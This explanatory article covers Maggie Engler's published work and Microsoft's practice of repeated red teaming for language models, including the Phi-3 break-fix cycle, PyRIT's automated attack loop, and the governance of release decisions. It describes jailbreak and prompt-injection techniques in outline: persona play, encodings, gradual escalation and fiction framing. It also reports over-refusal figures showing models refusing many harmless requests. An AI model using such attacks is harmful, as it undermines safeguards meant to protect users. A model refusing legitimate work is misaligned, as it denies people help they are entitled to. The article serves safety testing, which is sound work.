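# Maggie Engler on red teaming as part of the model development cycle

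## Who Maggie Engler is and what Engler has published on red teaming

Maggie Engler is a machine-learning engineer and researcher who works on the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Her background is in cybersecurity. Engler's *CV* (2024) lists a summer at the US National Security Agency, an internship on fuzzing (feeding a program many machine-generated inputs to see which ones break it) and a job at Duo Security detecting fraudulent logins. In 2020 she moved into trust and safety, the work of keeping abuse off internet platforms, first at the Global Disinformation Index and then for two years at Twitter, where she built tools against spam and manipulation. The Trust & Safety Professional Association credits her as a co-author of its curriculum chapter on automated systems and AI. She joined the Safety team of the chatbot startup Inflection AI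 in February 2023. About a year later Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired much of its staff, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). Tech Brew names only two co-founders among the people hired, but the dates fit Engler's own move to Microsoft. In November 2025 *Margaret Engler*, a biography from Georgetown University, where she later taught, listed her as a Member of Technical Staff at Microsoft AI, improving and evaluating the safety of language models. In March 2026 her publisher Manning's author page, *Maggie Engler*, still described her as working on language-model safety.

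Engler's name appears on work that treats attacking a model as a routine part of building it, but it is hard to say how much of that view is hers. No known interview or solo article by her argues for it in full. The available sources are a report she wrote alone, a book she wrote with one coauthor, and a technical report with 31 contributors.

### Red teaming and the terms around it

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, as a hostile or careless user might, to find failures before others do. According to Microsoft, the name comes from Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had a red team play the Soviets and a blue team play the United States and its allies, and security engineers later borrowed it for people who try to break into their own employer's systems. Testers attack a language model mostly through conversation, by typing something, reading the reply and trying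 again.

The tester is usually attacking the model's safety post-training. A language model first learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, which doesn't by itself teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further to handle such requests safely, typically on examples of good replies and on pairs in which one reply is better than the other. A jailbreak is an input designed to get around this training. For example, the user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in a simple code.

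Developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. XSTest, for example, has 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 200 harmful ones that most models should refuse. The score is the refusal rate in each group. Because the questions stay the same, a developer can compare this month's version of a model with last month's.

Red teaming can find problems that a benchmark would miss, as a harmless example from Microsoft shows. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) report on the safety training of Microsoft's Phi-3 family of small language models. Fluent speakers of Chinese, Dutch and Spanish tested a later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand. The model typically refused direct requests for harmful content in all three languages, but it often wrote the refusal in English. A benchmark that only counts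 refusals would mark those answers correct. A person chatting in Dutch would notice the switch to English immediately, and a user who reads no English may not know why the request failed.

### The 2023 report on extremism

*Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism* (Engler, 2023) is the publication that most clearly gives Engler's own views. It surveys how violent extremists might use tools that generate text, images and voices, but includes no red teaming of a model. The publisher was the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit with more than 20 member technology companies that tries to keep terrorists from exploiting digital platforms. The cover says she wrote it "in collaboration with" GIFCT's Red Team Working Group, but the recommended citation names only Engler, so it is fair to treat the claims as hers.

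GIFCT asked the working group to look two to five years ahead, scrutinise newer technology and point out where designers should build in more safety. This kind of forecasting and attacking a model both require someone to think like an adversary, but a forecast produces a list of things to worry about, while an attack exposes specific failures in a specific version of the model, which its developers can then try to fix.

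Engler's forecast was fairly restrained. She went through propaganda, personalised recruitment and malware, and concluded that generative AI mostly changes the economics: extremists could do familiar things faster, more cheaply and to a higher standard. On malware she thought it unlikely, as of 2023, that the models would let people without technical skills exploit security holes, because such people could find the same code on forums. (That was a judgement about 2023 models, and she expected it to weaken as they improved.)

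One of Engler's examples comes close to an argument for testing before release. In January 2023 the startup ElevenLabs announced new funding for its text-to-voice generator. Just over a week later, users of the message board 4chan were making fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things, and the company said it was exploring safeguards. Engler uses the episode to illustrate misuse and draws no lesson about testing, but ElevenLabs staff would probably have found the same problem if they had spent a few days trying to misuse the tool themselves.

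Engler calls language models' robustness to adversarial inputs one of the most important areas of ongoing research, and notes that training on human and AI feedback measurably improves it. Her doubts concern what careful developers can't control. Old models with weaker safeguards may stay in circulation. Open-source models give extremists a way to avoid safeguards, and the far-right social network Gab was already promising models with no hate-speech filters. Detection is also unreliable, and OpenAI's own classifier at the time caught only 26% of AI-written texts.

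From this she concludes that there is "no total mitigation" of the risks of generative AI, only risk management. The measures she lists include technical safeguards, detection, threat intelligence, public literacy campaigns, and "a safety-centric approach to the design, development, and deployment of AI products".

Both statements are relevant to red teaming but broader than it. "No total mitigation" describes a world that includes models no responsible company controls. Engler is not arguing that a thoroughly tested model can still fail, though the phrase is compatible with that idea. In the phrase about design, development and deployment, Engler spreads safety work over the whole life of a product but does not call for attacking the model at each stage. That phrase is still the closest Engler has come, writing alone, to the idea of testing throughout development.

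Her employer at the time, Inflection, was much more explicit. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* calls on the industry to replace "launch and iterate" with "iterate and launch", which means stress-testing a model many times before releasing it to the public. Inflection assigned pre-launch reviews to an in-house safety team, and a model that failed the company's internal standards could not launch. Engler worked on Inflection's Safety team, so she very likely knew this process firsthand, but the policy states the company's position and can't be quoted as her opinion.

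### Two editions of a book

Engler and Numa Dhamani, a specialist in natural language processing, wrote *Introduction to Generative AI*, a guide for readers with no technical background. Its fifth chapter is about misuse, and the two editions describe that chapter differently.

In the first edition of *Introduction to Generative AI*, Dhamani and Engler (2024) open the chapter with a list of what it covers: adversarial attacks, chatbots caught up in political debates, the causes of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and misuse in specialised professions. Red teaming is not on the list. In the second edition, published in December 2025, the chapter's title now includes "Challenges and responsible testing", its list includes red-teaming strategies for finding vulnerabilities and strengthening defences, and a section near the end is headed "Red teaming LLMs", as the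 extract in Manning's *Misuse and adversarial attacks* shows.

This is decent evidence that the subject became more important to the two authors between February 2024 and December 2025, but weaker evidence about why. The first edition may well mention red teaming in passing, since a contents list includes only what authors want to advertise. On the "about this book" page of Manning's *Introduction to Generative AI, Second Edition*, the authors list new chapters on prompt engineering and AI agents and wider coverage of data governance and several technical developments, but not red teaming. Engler's move to Microsoft between the two editions could explain the addition, as could the spread of the practice across the industry.

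The later chapter's summary defines red teaming as simulating attacks on a model or system to identify vulnerabilities, and calls it "an effective method of testing safety mitigations against harmful outputs". This recommends red teaming as a way to find out whether a defence works, without guaranteeing that a system that passes the test is safe.

Manning's online guide to the chapter, which may be in the publisher's words rather than the authors', describes the contents in more detail. Testers can devise attacks by hand or use automated frameworks, and companies can also run contests and crowdsource the testing. The attacks include putting a request in a format that was rare in the model's training data, giving the model a persona, and steering a conversation towards a forbidden subject over many turns. Another is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the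 model will read, such as a web page. The user may then be innocent, unlike in the usual jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

The guide also lists ways a developer can address a known failure, and says that every option takes effort, reduces precision or inconveniences the user.

- More safety post-training changes the model itself. It takes the most work, and it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch.
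- The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message. This takes minutes, but a persistent user may talk the model out of following them.
- A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or replies. It leaves the model alone, and it will block some harmless messages along with the harmful ones.
- Architectural boundaries restrict what the model can reach, such as private data or other software, so that a successful attack does less damage.
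- Monitoring after release catches some of what every earlier measure missed, though by then real users have met the problem.

Most of these fixes affect how often to test, because a rewritten prompt or a retrained model is a new system that the old test results don't cover.

All of this is joint work by Dhamani and Engler. Their view of Microsoft's methods is not quite an outsider's, since the endorsements Manning prints for *Introduction to Generative AI, Second Edition* (Dhamani and Engler, 2025) include one from Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, and one from Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI Red Team.

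### The Phi-3 report

That team is Microsoft's central group for attacking the company's own AI models and products. It helped write *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, the fullest statement of the approach discussed here. The report describes a "break-fix" cycle of repeatedly testing a model, finding its failures and training against them. Of the 31 named contributors, 12 belong to the team that trained the models, two to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and 17, including Engler, to the AI Red Team.

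The author list does not record who did what. Engler may have run tests, designed them, or written part of the text. The dates suggest but do not establish that she joined the project late. Microsoft released the first Phi-3 models in April 2024, within weeks of its deal with Inflection, and the further round of testing in several languages concerned models it announced that August. The list does show that Engler took part in this work and allowed her name to appear on the report. She therefore contributed to the report's position, but any statement quoted from it comes from all 31 people listed.

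Microsoft's later writing requires even more caution as evidence of Engler's views. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 of the company's generative AI products, including that red teaming is not the same as safety benchmarking. Thirteen of the 17 red teamers on the Phi-3 list co-wrote the paper, but Engler did not, so its lessons are evidence of what her colleagues think.

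### The position in three claims

With the credits sorted out, the position comes to this:

1. Developers should red-team a model repeatedly while they are building it, and train against what they find each time. The Phi-3 contributors say so outright, as does Inflection's policy. Engler's own report supports only the wider idea that safety belongs in every stage of a product's life.
2. The testers should be separate from the people who train the model, and they should have automated tools. This comes from the Phi-3 report, whose red team worked independently of the safety-training team and used PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated attacks. The book covers both manual and automated testing, so the part about tools has some backing from Dhamani and Engler.
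3. Nobody should treat the result as proof that the model is safe. The Phi-3 contributors write that no single set of metrics can capture everything that might go wrong with a model, and Engler, writing alone in 2023 about generative AI as a whole, held that its risks can be managed but not eliminated.

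## Testing once before release or repeatedly during development

The first of those claims is that developers should attack a model repeatedly while they build it. A simpler alternative is to finish the model, freeze it, have a red team attack it once and then decide whether to release it.

### The case for a single test

Because old results don't cover a retrained model, a company that tests in March, retrains twice and ships in June has no results for the version its customers will use. A test of the finished version avoids this. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for example, the company reports running its tests for abuse and for worrying tendencies on the final release checkpoint. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.)

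Testing once also takes less work. In a 2023 account of its red team's work, Microsoft writes that dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours probing the new Bing chatbot before its release. Few companies could do that for every intermediate version, and much of the effort would go into finding faults that ordinary further training would remove.

Perhaps the best argument for testing once before release is that a single test with a pass mark fixed in advance forces someone to decide yes or no, whereas a developer who can keep resubmitting may eventually pass by luck. Suppose a red team has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious fault, and the developer submits five slightly different versions that all have it. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This assumes that testers forget everything between rounds, which real testers don't, but it shows why "we tested it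 five times" can be weaker evidence than it sounds.

### The case for repetition

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on how organisations should use red teaming, compares it to acceptance testing, in which a customer checks software before taking delivery. A customer who finds a serious fault can send the software back, but a developer who finds one in its own finished model has to fix it and test again. The developer will therefore need more than one test unless the model passes the first.

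A week before launch, a developer can still add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, but probably can't rebuild the training data. Microsoft makes a similar point when it recommends testing both the base model and the application. Its experts attacked the base model, GPT-4, before the company developed Bing Chat. Testing at that stage shows how people might misuse a model and which products it suits, and the findings can improve later versions of the model. A test of the finished service would have come too late to influence the choice of model. Red teamers then attacked the whole search service built around GPT-4, including safety measures that the bare model didn't have, because testing the model alone would have missed faults in the rest of the service.

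Microsoft also argues that AI products need several rounds of red teaming because they change faster than ordinary software, as developers keep rewriting the instructions given to the model. It adds that a language model can answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If a prompt works 5% of the time, a tester who sends it once will probably see nothing wrong, but one who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. This is a good reason to make many attempts, but they could all take place within one large test, so only the first argument, about change, requires testers to come back later.

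Some of the changes come from the fixes themselves, which is why *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* tells organisations to check that a fix hasn't introduced new problems. Training for other goals can also cause problems. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes the use of a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer. In one audit, 87.8% of the replies that broke the company's safety policy still scored at least 3 on what appears to be a five-point scale. Training towards such scores alone would reward many unsafe replies, so the developers gave any reply that broke the policy the lowest possible reward, however well written it was.

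A single round can also miss subtle failures because obvious ones hide them. If a model answers a blunt harmful request, testers have little reason to check whether it would also answer the same request inside a story, so they may discover the second weakness only after training has removed the first.

### The five stages of the break-fix cycle

The contributors to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* turned this reasoning into a procedure with five stages, which they repeated several times.

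1. Dataset curation: they gathered public safety datasets, used GPT-4 to rewrite some of the answers, and created new data aimed at specific risks that the red team had reported.
2. Safety post-training: they mixed the safety data with other examples of preferred replies and trained the model on the mixture.
3. Evaluation: they measured both safety and general quality at every checkpoint, and used the results to choose release candidates, the versions good enough to consider releasing.
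4. Red teaming: a separate team attacked those candidates, by hand and with software.
5. Vulnerability identification: they combined the benchmark results with the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should address.

Stages 2 and 3 also form a smaller loop. The developers trained several candidates on different mixtures of data, compared their scores, and shortlisted some before sending a model to the red team. This saves the testers time, because software can filter out poor candidates without a human attacking them.

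The procedure is less continuous than the phrase "throughout development" suggests. The red team tested release candidates, and the contributors describe no red teaming during the first phase of training, when the model learns to predict text. In effect, Phi-3 went through a series of pre-release tests with retraining in between, which is closer to the single-test position than it first appears. Advocates of a single test also have one good point, which is that someone still has to test the version that ships after the last fix.

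### How a fix gets into the model

Stage 2 used two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and one good reply, and adjusts the model to make each word of the reply more likely given the words before it. If π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with adjustable settings θ gives reply y to prompt x, SFT lowers −log π_θ(y | x) across all the examples. These examples show what the model should do, but none directly shows what it should avoid.

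Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

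Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before DPO began, usually the result of SFT. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and 𝔼 means the average over all the pairs.

In words, the first fraction measures how much more likely the good reply has become than it was in the frozen copy. The second does the same for the bad reply. The loss is small when the good reply has gained a lot of ground on the bad one. At the start the two models are identical, both fractions equal 1, and the loss for each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the good reply becomes 100 times more likely and the bad one 100 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.34. (Such factors are ordinary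 for a reply of several dozen words, because the probabilities of the individual words multiply.)

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even while the good reply becomes less likely, if the bad one's likelihood falls faster. The formula also covers only the prompts in the dataset. Any change in the model's behaviour on other prompts is a side effect that developers can discover only by testing.

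### An invented failure, from discovery to retest

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to admit to being a program whenever a user sincerely asks. The chatbot does so when asked directly. Then a red teamer has it play a pen pal called Anna, chats about the weather for a few minutes, and asks, joking aside, whether Anna is a real person. The chatbot replies that she is.

The tester records the conversation and writes 30 variations with different characters and wordings. The chatbot claims to be human in 18 of them, which shows a pattern. The developers conclude that the chatbot fails when a user sincerely asks, in the middle of a game, whether it is human.

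The developers write new training data for it. Some examples, used for SFT, contain only a good reply, in which the chatbot says it is an AI program and offers to carry on with the story. Others, used for DPO, pair that reply as the preferred answer with the one about Leeds as the rejected answer. The developers then retrain the chatbot and run the usual benchmarks, which show no loss of general quality.

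The red team now repeats the original 30 conversations and finds one failure instead of 18. It also tries 30 new conversations that the developers have never seen and finds three failures. The chatbot seems to have learned something more general than the wording of the examples.

But another tester asks for a bedtime story about Pinocchio. When Pinocchio asks the fairy whether he is a real boy, the chatbot interrupts the story to explain that it is an AI language model. The training has linked the question too closely to that explanation, so the next round needs examples in which a character asks the question and the story continues. If the company had tested only once, fixed the pen-pal problem and released the model, its customers would have discovered the Pinocchio problem.

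### The 75% result

To find out whether their cycle worked, the Phi-3 researchers compared models before and after several rounds, using prompts from the red team. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average across several categories of harm. The researchers warn that the rates of harmful responses in this test are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke them.

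A fall of that size is good evidence that the safety training had an effect. It is much weaker evidence that repeating the training helped, because the comparison is between models with and without safety training, and almost any competent safety training should beat none. The contributors write that repeated rounds, rather than a single round of fine-tuning, were necessary to deal with a realistic range of risks. They may well be right, but they didn't test a model that had received the same amount of training data in one large round, or report how much each round contributed. If most of the improvement came in the first round, the case for the later ones would be weak.

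They also don't say whether they kept the scored prompts out of the training data, which is a real risk because the red team's findings were a source of new data. Retesting old prompts is still worthwhile, as it was in the pen-pal example, because it shows whether a fix has held, but it doesn't show how the model would handle new attacks. And because 75% is a relative figure, it could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

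A fair comparison of single and repeated red teaming would give two copies of the same model the same amount of safety data. One copy would get all of it at once, after a single round of red teaming. The other would get it in four parts, each based on a new attack on the latest version. A new red team would then attack both copies with prompts that neither set of developers had seen. The test should also count how often each copy refuses harmless requests, because a model could otherwise get the best score by refusing everything.

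### What the safety training cost

The Phi-3 contributors measured refusals of harmless requests using XSTest. Many of its safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program. The table gives the 2024 results for the finished Phi-3 models and four others.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
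| Phi-3-mini | 150 (75.0%) | 58 (23.2%) |
| Phi-3-small | 193 (96.5%) | 66 (26.4%) |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 (79.0%) | 31 (12.4%) |
| Phi-2 | 3 (1.5%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Mistral 7B | 8 (4.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| Gemma 7B | 191 (95.5%) | 54 (21.6%) |
| Llama-3-In 8B | 163 (81.5%) | 6 (2.4%) |

Phi-3-small refused nearly every unsafe prompt, but it also refused more than a quarter of the safe ones. Compared with Meta's Llama-3-In, it refused 30 more unsafe prompts and 60 more safe ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm an unsafe answer would do and how many of the users are asking harmless questions.

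The report describes a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Llama-3-In shows that the trade-off isn't fixed, since it had five more correct refusals than Phi-3-medium and 25 fewer wrong ones. The report says Llama-3-In "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference, because it wrongly refused only a fifth as many safe prompts. The report gives no XSTest scores from the earlier rounds, so readers can't tell whether each round made the models refuse more harmless prompts.

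When Microsoft AI later trained MAI-Thinking-1, it added borderline prompts that the model should answer, and penalised unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers. It also used a different training method, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and other programs score them.

### Repeated red teaming in Microsoft's 2026 models

The MAI-Thinking-1 report is the clearest sign that Microsoft has kept to repeated testing. Red teamers carried out fifteen engagements across the early, middle and late stages of development. They ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each five to ten conversational turns long, in 25 policy categories, and made the tests broader and harder as the model became more capable.

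Different testers, working on different versions, kept succeeding with the same six patterns, which a single test could not have shown. For example, they hid harmful requests in fiction, claimed a professional qualification, or escalated slowly from an innocent beginning. Microsoft AI concluded that the patterns outlast any individual prompt, and now uses them as a checklist when it collects new prompts.

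Successful attacks in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22% overall from before the fixes to the final candidate. Microsoft AI reports falls of about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. Three of those four are well above 22%, so either mental-health attacks made up most of the total or the categories Microsoft AI doesn't quote improved by less. The 22% isn't directly comparable with Phi-3's 75%, because the Phi-3 baseline had no safety alignment at all and MAI-Thinking-1 faced harder attacks as it improved. Neither figure is compared with the result of a single round of red teaming. The question about held-out prompts also applies here, because Microsoft AI used its findings on fiction to build both a safety evaluation and new training data.

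Fifteen rounds also don't guarantee fifteen times the coverage. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that repeating the process need not widen coverage if the developer assembles the red team in the same way each time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports experimental evidence that changing the type of risk named in the instructions altered the harms testers drew out about as much as changing the model did. Microsoft AI gave its human testers a prepared list of scenarios, each with a target category, and left the model's use of software tools outside the scope of these internal tests. A sixteenth round with the same scope would not have tested tool use either. Rewriting the brief between rounds takes almost no effort and is probably more useful than another round with the old one.

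Microsoft has tested its recent models in different ways. Its red team tested an image generator over several rounds, before and after fixes, which Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2 Model Card* calls a "break-fix cycle". For a specialised security model, the red team began its four-part assessment only after training was complete, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026). Microsoft said it released that model with deliberately cautious safeguards because it was the company's first model built for security work. The safeguards may block legitimate requests, and Microsoft said it might adjust them after more testing. Making safeguards more cautious is something a developer can still do after training ends. For a coding model released two weeks later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists security benchmarks and tests of the live service with its filters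 switched on, but doesn't mention red teaming.

When a company releases models frequently, the distinction between testing once and testing repeatedly becomes less clear. Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on 27 July 2026 and announced its successor on 17 November in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). A company that tests each version once and uses the results to train the next is running a break-fix cycle with rounds of about four months. But customers use the model between these rounds, so they encounter failures that an internal round might have caught.

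## Who should do the testing: independent teams, automated tools and other labs' practice

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* calls the AI Red Team that tested the models "centralized and independent". It was centralized because one team serves the whole company, and independent because it worked separately from the people doing the safety training, although both groups worked for Microsoft.

### What separation from the trainers achieves

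The red team looked for harmful content about current events, phishing and cybersecurity, fairness and bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. These categories followed Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI. The trainers' datasets had their own categories, which didn't have to match the red team's.

The mismatch is useful because people who write both the training data and the test tend to leave the same gap in both. Suppose the trainers think of hate speech mainly as slurs and collect thousands of examples that contain them. If they also write the test, it will be full of slurs and the model will do well. Someone working from a different list might ask for a politely worded essay on why one ethnic group deserves fewer rights, and the model might write it. Trainers who have spent a month on a fix also want it to have worked, which makes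 them poor judges of borderline replies.

This advantage shrinks with repeated rounds. The red team's findings shaped the next training data, so each round brought that data closer to what the team tended to look for. New testers or new categories would restore some of the advantage.

A tester who never talks to the developers may waste days on parts of the system that don't matter. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, said on the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* that her work involves far more "purple teaming" than traditional red teaming does. In purple teaming, the attackers (red) work closely with the defenders (blue). This probably finds and fixes faults faster, but testers who helped design a fix will judge it less impartially.

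### How much one central team can test

Few product teams could assemble the range of people on Microsoft's AI Red Team. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team in 2018, writes in the SC Media commentary *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that its staff include specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers, and that together they speak 17 languages fluently.

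There aren't enough independent red teamers to test everything, though. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews. The comparison is crude, because the periods overlap by only six months and one operation can cover several products, but most launches evidently don't get their own operation. Microsoft reserves the team for new and high-impact technology.

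Product teams do much of the remaining testing themselves. One example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for a user. The AI Red Team helped to identify its main risks, including hidden instructions in the material it reads. The team developing Cowork then evaluated how well it resisted them. Microsoft reports good results, which may well be accurate, but they come from the people who built the product.

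### Whether the red team can block a release

A more basic objection is that the testers' employer wants to sell the product, even when the testers are separate from the trainers. An internal red team may hesitate to report a fault that would delay a launch, or may report it and be ignored, so much depends on who makes the final decision about the launch.

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), executives decide whether to deploy the company's most capable models. Staff send their assessment results and a recommendation to deploy to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The officers or their delegates then approve or reject it. Microsoft promises to pause development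 and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough. The framework also provides for internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting by employees, but it doesn't mention the AI Red Team by name or give it a veto.

Members of the team describe a similarly limited role. In an episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Westerhoff compares the team to an "indicator light" and says that it is not the mechanic. The host adds that her work directly informs senior executives. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write that the team's task is only to identify risks, while product teams develop the fixes. So the red team can warn the people who decide, and there is no public basis for saying that it can overrule them. (The framework dates from February 2025, so it can't show who approved Phi-3 in April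 2024.)

This arrangement is defensible because a competent red team nearly always finds something, so a veto triggered by any finding would stop nearly every release. Somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefit, and red teamers have no special skill at that. But the executives who make this judgment also answer for the company's revenue. A modest remedy would be to require them to give written reasons whenever they release a model with a serious fault that the red team has reported.

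### The four Phi-3 test settings

For Phi-3, the red team imagined two kinds of attacker and gave each of them single requests and longer conversations.

| | Single request | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled attacker | Asks directly, in English, for harmful content | GPT-4 plays the user and keeps asking, through PyRIT |
| Intermediate attacker | Disguises the same requests with simple encodings or published jailbreaks | A human tester wins the model's agreement step by step, or escalates gradually |

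The low-skilled attacker is a typical chatbot user who asks for harmful content directly. The intermediate one knows that safeguards exist and tries to get round them. The red team ran the same tests on Gemma-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-In, which shows whether Phi-3 was riskier than models anyone could already download.

The table includes no expert attacker. Microsoft focused on the most common ways users might obtain harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend that priority by arguing that simple techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised ones and that real attackers prefer them. Siva Kumar's team found support for this when it searched forums where people trade jailbreaks. Handwritten ones were widespread, but the computer-generated strings of characters that researchers study didn't appear. This is a good reason to test simple attacks first, but a weaker reason to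 test only those on an open model such as Phi-3, because a skilled person can download the model and retrain it to remove the safeguards. Conversations with the original model can't test for that.

A failed attack can also mislead testers. A small model may give a harmless reply to an encoded request because it can't decode the request, so the reply isn't evidence about its safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained". They found that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, and they warn that following instructions better may make a model easier to jailbreak. A pass on the smallest model therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about larger models in the same family.

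### How PyRIT attacks a model

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, in February (Microsoft, 2024). Roman Lutz, an engineer on the red team, told the Talk Python podcast that it began as a way to spare colleagues from copying prompts out of spreadsheets. Early versions stored the prompts in a database and resent them all with one command. That suits repeated testing because the team can quickly rerun earlier attacks on a newer model.

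The full loop, as Lutz explains it, works like this:

1. The tester chooses a harm to look for, and supplies some starting prompts and perhaps a strategy.
2. An attacking language model writes a prompt designed to produce that harm. Ordinary models tend to refuse such work, so Microsoft trained one not to.
3. A "converter" may transform the prompt, for example by translating it. PyRIT stores both versions so that testers can still read the results later.
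4. PyRIT sends the prompt to the target. Testers prefer to go through the same app or web page as a customer, because the product may not be running the version of the model that its developers think it is.
5. A scorer judges the reply. The scorer can be a language model, a fixed rule or a person, and testers can combine several. They might count an attack as successful only if the model didn't refuse and a second check detected violent content.
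6. If the attack failed, the attacking model gets feedback and writes another prompt. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or reaches a set number of turns.

PyRIT lets a person edit or replace a prompt before it is sent and decide the score. Anyone can download the tool, but Microsoft has not released the specially trained attacking model, for safety reasons, so an outsider who runs the public tool is not repeating exactly what the red team does.

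### Why people checked the scores

Lutz calls scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming, and says that a scorer with 80% accuracy is no use. Suppose, for example, that PyRIT collects 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful, and the scorer is right 80% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 40 of the harmful replies and miss ten, and it will also flag 190 of the 950 harmless ones. About five in six of the 230 flagged replies will be false alarms, and a tester who reads all 230 will still not have found the ten harmful replies that the scorer missed.

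Scoring errors do extra damage inside a loop because each score determines the next step. If an attack is wrongly scored as a success, the conversation ends, even though it might have exposed a real flaw in the target model two turns later. When a successful attack is scored as a failure, the attacking model goes on to revise a prompt that had already worked.

The Phi-3 red team checked PyRIT's scores by hand and corrected them where necessary. Later work at Microsoft supports that caution. The company says its researchers have found significant problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to judge another, problems that can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

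Separately from the red team's work, Phi-3's developers had GPT-4 simulate hostile conversations and score the replies. On the jailbreak test, 10.7% of Phi-3-small's replies showed at least some harm, against 15.0% for the older Phi-2. That gap is modest, given that Phi-3-small refused nearly every unsafe prompt in XSTest and Phi-2 refused almost none. The two tests measure different things, and Phi-2 may have been too weak to write convincing harmful answers. But GPT-4's scoring may also have missed real differences, and someone would have to read the conversations to find out.

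The red team also ran the intermediate attacker's conversations by hand. Gradual escalation requires the tester to read each reply and judge how far the next message can go, which was probably hard to automate well at the time. The later tests of Phi-3.5-MoE show why long conversations are worth the effort. The model resisted well-known jailbreaks, yet a role-playing strategy spread over several turns produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested. (People ran all of those tests, so the result is evidence for long conversations rather than for human testers.)

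By January 2025, PyRIT included an automated version of gradual escalation. Westerhoff says this is typical: a person discovers a technique, the team makes sure it is robust, and engineers add it to the tool.

### What more than 100 products taught the red team

Bullwinkel and colleagues report more than 80 red teaming operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *PyRIT* (2024), a paper on the toolkit from the same month, reports that the team used it in "100+ red teaming operations", so one of the two figures for operations is probably a count of products. Bullwinkel and colleagues thank Engler for feedback on their paper, which suggests she read a draft but not that she agreed with all of it.

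They argue that fully manual testing became impractical as the number of products grew, along with the range of things that could go wrong with each, so automation was unavoidable. Software can try many more combinations of attack and harm than people can, and it can send the same prompt repeatedly to estimate how often that prompt works.

The team argues that people should stay involved because software judges some replies badly. A language model can tell whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons, where a dangerous answer and a harmless one may differ in a single detail. In several operations the team had to ask specialists. Testers also need to know what counts as offensive in a particular culture. Some failures depend on how a reply would feel to the person reading it. The team has played users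 who had lost a relative or who talked of harming themselves, and is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies.

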